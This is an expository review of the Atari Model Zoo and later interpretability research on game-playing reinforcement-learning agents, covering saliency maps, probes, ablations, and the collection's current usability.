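In the maze game Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or setting it to random values, and had the agent play 50 games under each condition. The agent did worse, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. Saliency was therefore a poor predictor of how much the display affected the agent's play.

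Finally, Atrey and colleagues tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the five enemies showed no consistent relationship between distance and salience. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, so the pattern people had seen wasn't there. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't be relied on to confirm them.

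One objection to blurring or masking the screen is that it creates images the game would never produce, so the network's response to them may mean little. This objection doesn't apply to the movies or the patch finder, which use real frames. It applies more strongly to activation maximization than to saliency maps, because activation maximization starts from noise.

Their complaint about subjective labels applies to all three tools, but "this neuron tracks the submarine" is easier to test than "this agent aims at tunnels". The zoo's recordings include the console's memory, which contains the submarine's position. A researcher could run the recorded observations through the network and count how often the neuron's peak falls on the submarine, then do the same for the other 63 filters. Petroski Such and colleagues don't report these counts.

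The zoo's tools provide weaker evidence about an agent's behaviour than the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues criticized. A saliency map at least measures an effect on the agent's output. The movies, patches and artificial images of the submarine neuron show only what makes the neuron respond, and later layers might not use its output.

### Changing the network to see what the agent does

Hilton and colleagues tested whether an agent trained on CoinRun used a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws, which kill the player on contact. They edited the next layer's weights to block the feature, then ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 per cent of levels to 12.76 per cent, while deaths from enemies hardly changed, so the agent did use the feature to avoid buzzsaws. It also had other ways of detecting them, because the original agent died more often than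 the edited one, on 32 per cent of levels, when the buzzsaws were invisible.

The same edit could test the submarine neuron's role. If blocking the neuron made the Ape-X agent miss the surface or run into fish, and blocking other filters did much less harm, that would be good evidence that the agent uses the neuron to steer.

Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, have since taken this approach much further. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent was planning even though nobody had programmed it to. They say they avoided saliency methods because these can depend on subjective interpretation, and they cite Atrey and colleagues.

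They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The network therefore contained information about future moves, which is roughly as far as the zoo's team had got with the submarine.

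Bush and colleagues then wrote false plans into the network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To the activations for squares on the short route they added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never". At the start of the long route they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for 200 levels of each type:

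| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned pattern | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

In the control, random interference sent the agent the long way about 30 per cent of the time, which makes a success rate of 56 per cent much less striking. The results also varied widely between random patterns. Even so, the effect in the third layer is hard to explain unless the agent acts on these representations.

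Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same type and, like the zoo's team, began by looking at activations and judging what they seemed to represent. But they examined all 96 channels (a channel is the equivalent of one filter's map) and reported that they could not interpret 21. They classified 59 as "path channels", which store the future routes of the agent and the boxes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

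Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a good predictor of behaviour can be a poor means of changing it. They could make the agent take a different action 53.2 per cent of the time by editing the channels for its own movement, but only 20.7 per cent of the time by using a probe for the same information. They explain that earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The submarine neuron could also be a mere correlate, and none of the zoo's tools would reveal this. Sokoban is a favourable case because each position in the network's layers corresponds to one square of the board. Seaquest has no such grid, and the third-layer filters cover large, overlapping patches.

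Even a representation that influences an agent may not determine what it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the chess network Leela Chess Zero on puzzles with one clearly winning move. They collected 8,648 positions in which the network's middle layers preferred the winning move but its final output was a different one. The network still represented the moves that would follow the correct solution, and disturbing those representations made the solution less likely. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones such as sacrifices. When the researchers altered the activations to counter that preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

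## Who used the zoo afterwards, and can it still be used?

At least one later study ran the zoo's agents, comparing where game-playing networks and people direct their attention on the screen. There may be others, since papers often mention downloaded models only briefly in their methods sections. But many researchers who later studied Atari agents trained their own or got them elsewhere, sometimes even when the zoo had the algorithm they wanted. The zoo's software is now outdated and, more seriously, its files may no longer be online.

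### Do better agents look where people look?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, asked whether agents rely on the same parts of the screen as expert players. They made saliency maps for the agents with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. They then trained a network to predict where people would look, using eye-tracking data from players who could take their time over each frame. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56 on sessions not used to train it.

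Most of the study was about PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that the zoo doesn't include. Guo and colleagues trained 540 PPO agents on six games, which took 300 days of graphics-processor time. On average, the correlation between an agent's map and the predicted human map rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, and it tended to rise with the agent's score.

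To find out whether the pattern held for other algorithms, they loaded finished agents from the zoo and from Dopamine. They computed each agent's saliency maps on the same 100 frames per game, all taken from a PPO agent's play, and compared the agent's similarity to humans with its score:

| Game | Correlation between human-like attention and score |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 |
| Freeway | 0.74 |
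| Breakout | 0.63 |
| Seaquest | 0.55 |
| Frostbite | 0.30 (not significant) |

Each figure comes from 24 agents, which is consistent with five Dopamine runs each of DQN, Rainbow and C51, plus three zoo runs each of A2C, ES and GA. If that is the breakdown, the zoo supplied only nine of the agents, but they included every one that was not value-based.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because runs of the same algorithm tend to be similar. If those runs were nearly identical, each game would have only about six independent data points, one per algorithm. A correlation would then have to exceed 0.81 to be significant, and only the one for Ms. Pac-Man does. The choice of frames also matters. A Seaquest agent that never surfaces may behave oddly in scenes from a PPO agent's game simply because it has never encountered them.

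Guo and colleagues left the question of how training affects the other algorithms to future studies, citing limited resources. But the zoo already had untrained networks and snapshots from several stages of training for A2C, ES and GA. The blurring method needs about 290 altered copies of each frame, so 100 frames would take roughly 29,000 passes through a small network for each snapshot. This analysis would have required little computing compared with training a new agent, and it would have used the zoo's most unusual feature.

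They also found that PPO agents' attention in Seaquest was more human-like than usual just before the agents lost a life. In one example, both the agent and the simulated human attended to the empty oxygen gauge, but the agent failed to refill its tank. An agent that runs out of oxygen may have noticed the gauge without learning to respond to it. The same test on the zoo's A2C Seaquest agents could show whether they ignore the gauge altogether.

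### Why other researchers trained their own agents

Some studies needed agents that no general collection would contain. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested whether altered game images help people understand an agent's strategy. This required Pac-Man agents with visibly different aims, so the researchers trained three with different reward functions. The zoo's agents for a given game all try to maximize the same score.

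*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) presents D-REX, a method meant to train an agent that outperforms the one it learns from. The demonstrators therefore had to play better than chance but well below their potential. The researchers saved a PPO agent every 51,200 steps and chose suitable snapshots, whereas the zoo has only a handful per run. D-REX beat the demonstrator's best score in six of seven games, but in Pong it did worse than the demonstrator's average. Petroski Such and colleagues had suggested using the zoo's recordings for learning from demonstrations, but such research may require particular demonstrators, as D-REX did, rather than a large stock of them.

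The zoo's creators also had transfer learning in mind, since an agent trained on one game might learn a second game faster. *Zoo-Tuning* (2021) tested transfer between Atari games, but with its own agents; the "zoo" in its title means any set of trained networks. It trained agents on Seaquest and Riverraid and transferred what both had learned to Alien, Gopher and James Bond. In all three games, this worked better than starting from a single trained agent. The Atari zoo's weights would not have fitted these agents, which used a data-efficient version of Rainbow with two convolutional layers, because the zoo's networks have three.

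*On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) also studied transfer between Atari games, but used DQV and double DQN, two value-based algorithms that the zoo didn't have. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) is closer to the zoo's focus on how the choice of algorithm affects what a network learns. It trained PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents on three games each, then moved every agent to two further games. With three repetitions, this made 81 runs and took about 1,600 hours on modern graphics processors. Of these three algorithms, only DQN was in the zoo.

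In other cases the zoo had suitable agents. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) tried to imitate a Rainbow agent with a decision tree, which people can read more easily than a neural network. The researchers trained Rainbow for a million steps on each game, or about 4 million frames at the usual four frames per step. The zoo's Rainbow agents had trained for about 50 times as long. A good player's decisions may be easier or harder to explain than a beginner's, so the zoo's agents would have been a useful second test.

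### Predicting human play and brain activity

The zoo might also have saved work in two studies from Dresden. Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2025), in *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior*, recorded 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. They fed the screens each person had seen into three trained networks and used the networks' action values to predict which buttons the person pressed. The networks were a basic DQN, Ape-X and SEED, a newer agent with a recurrent memory that carries information from one moment to the next. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual button presses, after smoothing:

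| Game | DQN | Ape-X | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Breakout | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Space Invaders | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, did much the same with brain scans, and SEED again gave the best predictions. They downloaded SEED because they lacked the computing power to train it. They trained DQN for three days and Ape-X for eight, although the zoo had agents of both kinds. They probably did this partly because they had adapted the Ape-X code to their own game environment and analysis software.

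It is hard to say which of SEED's improvements made the difference. In the brain study, DQN had trained on about 60 million frames, Ape-X on 800 million and SEED on 40 billion, and SEED also had a different architecture. Haberland and colleagues (2025) say that testing the components separately would require more retraining than they could do. They examined the effect of training time by saving snapshots of DQN and Ape-X, but left out SEED because it had no intermediate snapshots available.

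### Other sources and bare citations

Researchers who wanted ready-made agents had alternatives to the Atari Model Zoo. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), a study of how small a change to the screen can fool an agent, took its agents from the RL Baselines Zoo. That collection accompanies Stable Baselines, a popular library for training agents, and supplied PPO and ACKTR agents as well as DQN and A2C. *Rastermap* (Stringer, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presented a method for sorting neurons so that those with similar activity appear side by side. The method was developed for recordings of animal brains, but the paper also applied it to Atari agents from the Stable-Baselines3 RL Zoo, the successor to the RL Baselines Zoo. The successor covers only seven Atari games, which is enough for a demonstration.

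Citations are a poor guide to how many people used Uber's zoo. For instance, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) cites the zoo paper, but it also cites PPO and a separate set of reinforcement learning programs, so the researchers may well have trained their own agents.

### What became of the team's plans

At the end of the 2019 paper, Petroski Such and colleagues listed many additions they hoped to see, including more algorithms such as PPO, networks with recurrent memory or attention, agents driven by curiosity instead of score, saliency maps, and better ways of visualizing neurons. They also invited other researchers to contribute. The only addition the team reported was IMPALA, which may never have reached the public collection.

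Other researchers later tried several of the team's ideas. For example, the team had proposed using a generative model to keep artificial images close to real game frames. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) did this in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a few months after the zoo's release. They apparently missed the zoo paper, since they wrote that they had found no earlier work using activation maximization on agents. Ordinary activation maximization failed on their agents, even with the usual penalties, so they trained an image generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play and searched only among the images it could produce.

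The researchers trained a double DQN agent on Seaquest and looked for screens on which it assigned a high value to a particular action. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed a nearly empty oxygen gauge. Since going up is the only sensible move in that situation, they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly of suffocation. This is a stronger result than the zoo's submarine neuron because it led to a correct prediction about the agent's behaviour.

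When agents played from the generator's reconstructions of the screen, the Pong score stayed at 14 but the Q*bert score fell from 64 to 31, evidently because the Q*bert images lacked something the agent needed.

Researchers also continued to compare evolution with other kinds of training without using the zoo. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) compared ES with PPO on several sets of tasks, including Atari games, and published videos of typical agents playing Centipede and Breakout. The zoo included ES agents but no PPO agents.

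### A larger collection with less variety

The closest replacement for the zoo came from a security company. In 2022 Bitdefender released more than 25,000 agents trained on 60 Atari games, in the hope of encouraging research on imitation and on agents that learn several tasks. The number needs some unpacking. It comes from 500 training runs with 51 snapshots each, so most of the "agents" are the same network at different ages. The zoo has more independent runs but far fewer snapshots of each:

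| | Atari Model Zoo | Newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A2C, Ape-X, ES, GA, DQN, Rainbow | DQN, Munchausen-DQN (a stronger variant), C51 |
| Training runs | At least 660, plus the imported agents | 500 |
| Models per run | Up to 10, but only 1 for DQN and Rainbow | 51 |
| Games | 55 | 60 or 28, depending on the algorithm |
| Format | TensorFlow 1 | PyTorch |
| Recordings | Frames, memory states and network activity | None, but a script plays and films new games |

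The newer collection is better for comparing value-based algorithms. Its snapshots would allow comparisons between agents with equal scores, which the zoo's DQN and Rainbow models don't allow. It also separates agents trained under different rules on randomness and lost lives. But only ten of each run's 51 snapshots come from the first half of training, so it is less suited to studying how an agent starts to learn.

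It has no policy-gradient or evolutionary agents, so researchers can't use it to repeat the zoo's main comparisons. It also lacks the zoo's ready-made recordings and tools for examining neurons. Someone who wants to know why A2C and ES play Seaquest alike would have to find the zoo's files or train new agents.

### Running the zoo today

The zoo's software requires a version of TensorFlow below 2.0, according to Uber Research's GitHub page for the project. TensorFlow 2 came out in September 2019, the month after the zoo's conference presentation, so the software was out of date almost at once. The last version of TensorFlow 1 needs Python 3.7 or earlier, and those versions no longer receive security updates. Lucid, the library used to generate the zoo's artificial images, doesn't support TensorFlow 2 either.

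These problems are inconvenient but solvable. A researcher can set up an isolated environment with the old versions, or use the zoo's package to export models to ONNX, a format that other frameworks can read. TensorFlow 2 also has a compatibility mode that can load frozen networks from the earlier version. The networks are small and standard in design, so copying their weights into a modern program would not take long.

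Running the agents in new games could be harder. The newer collection left out about half of the agents from two of its algorithms because they had been trained with an older Atari package, and the current package did not support many of the older one's game files. The zoo dates from the same period as the older package, so its users should check that an agent still achieves its original score before drawing conclusions from how it plays. Using the recordings avoids this problem.

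All of this depends on whether the files can still be downloaded. The GitHub page holds the code, but the models and recordings are hosted separately, so their downloads may not work even if the page is still up. Uber wound down AI Labs in 2020, and the contact address on the page is an Uber one. By 2022 it was unclear whether the agents were still available, and it still is. Anyone planning to use the zoo would do well to try downloading a model and its recording first and, if that works, save copies of everything they need.
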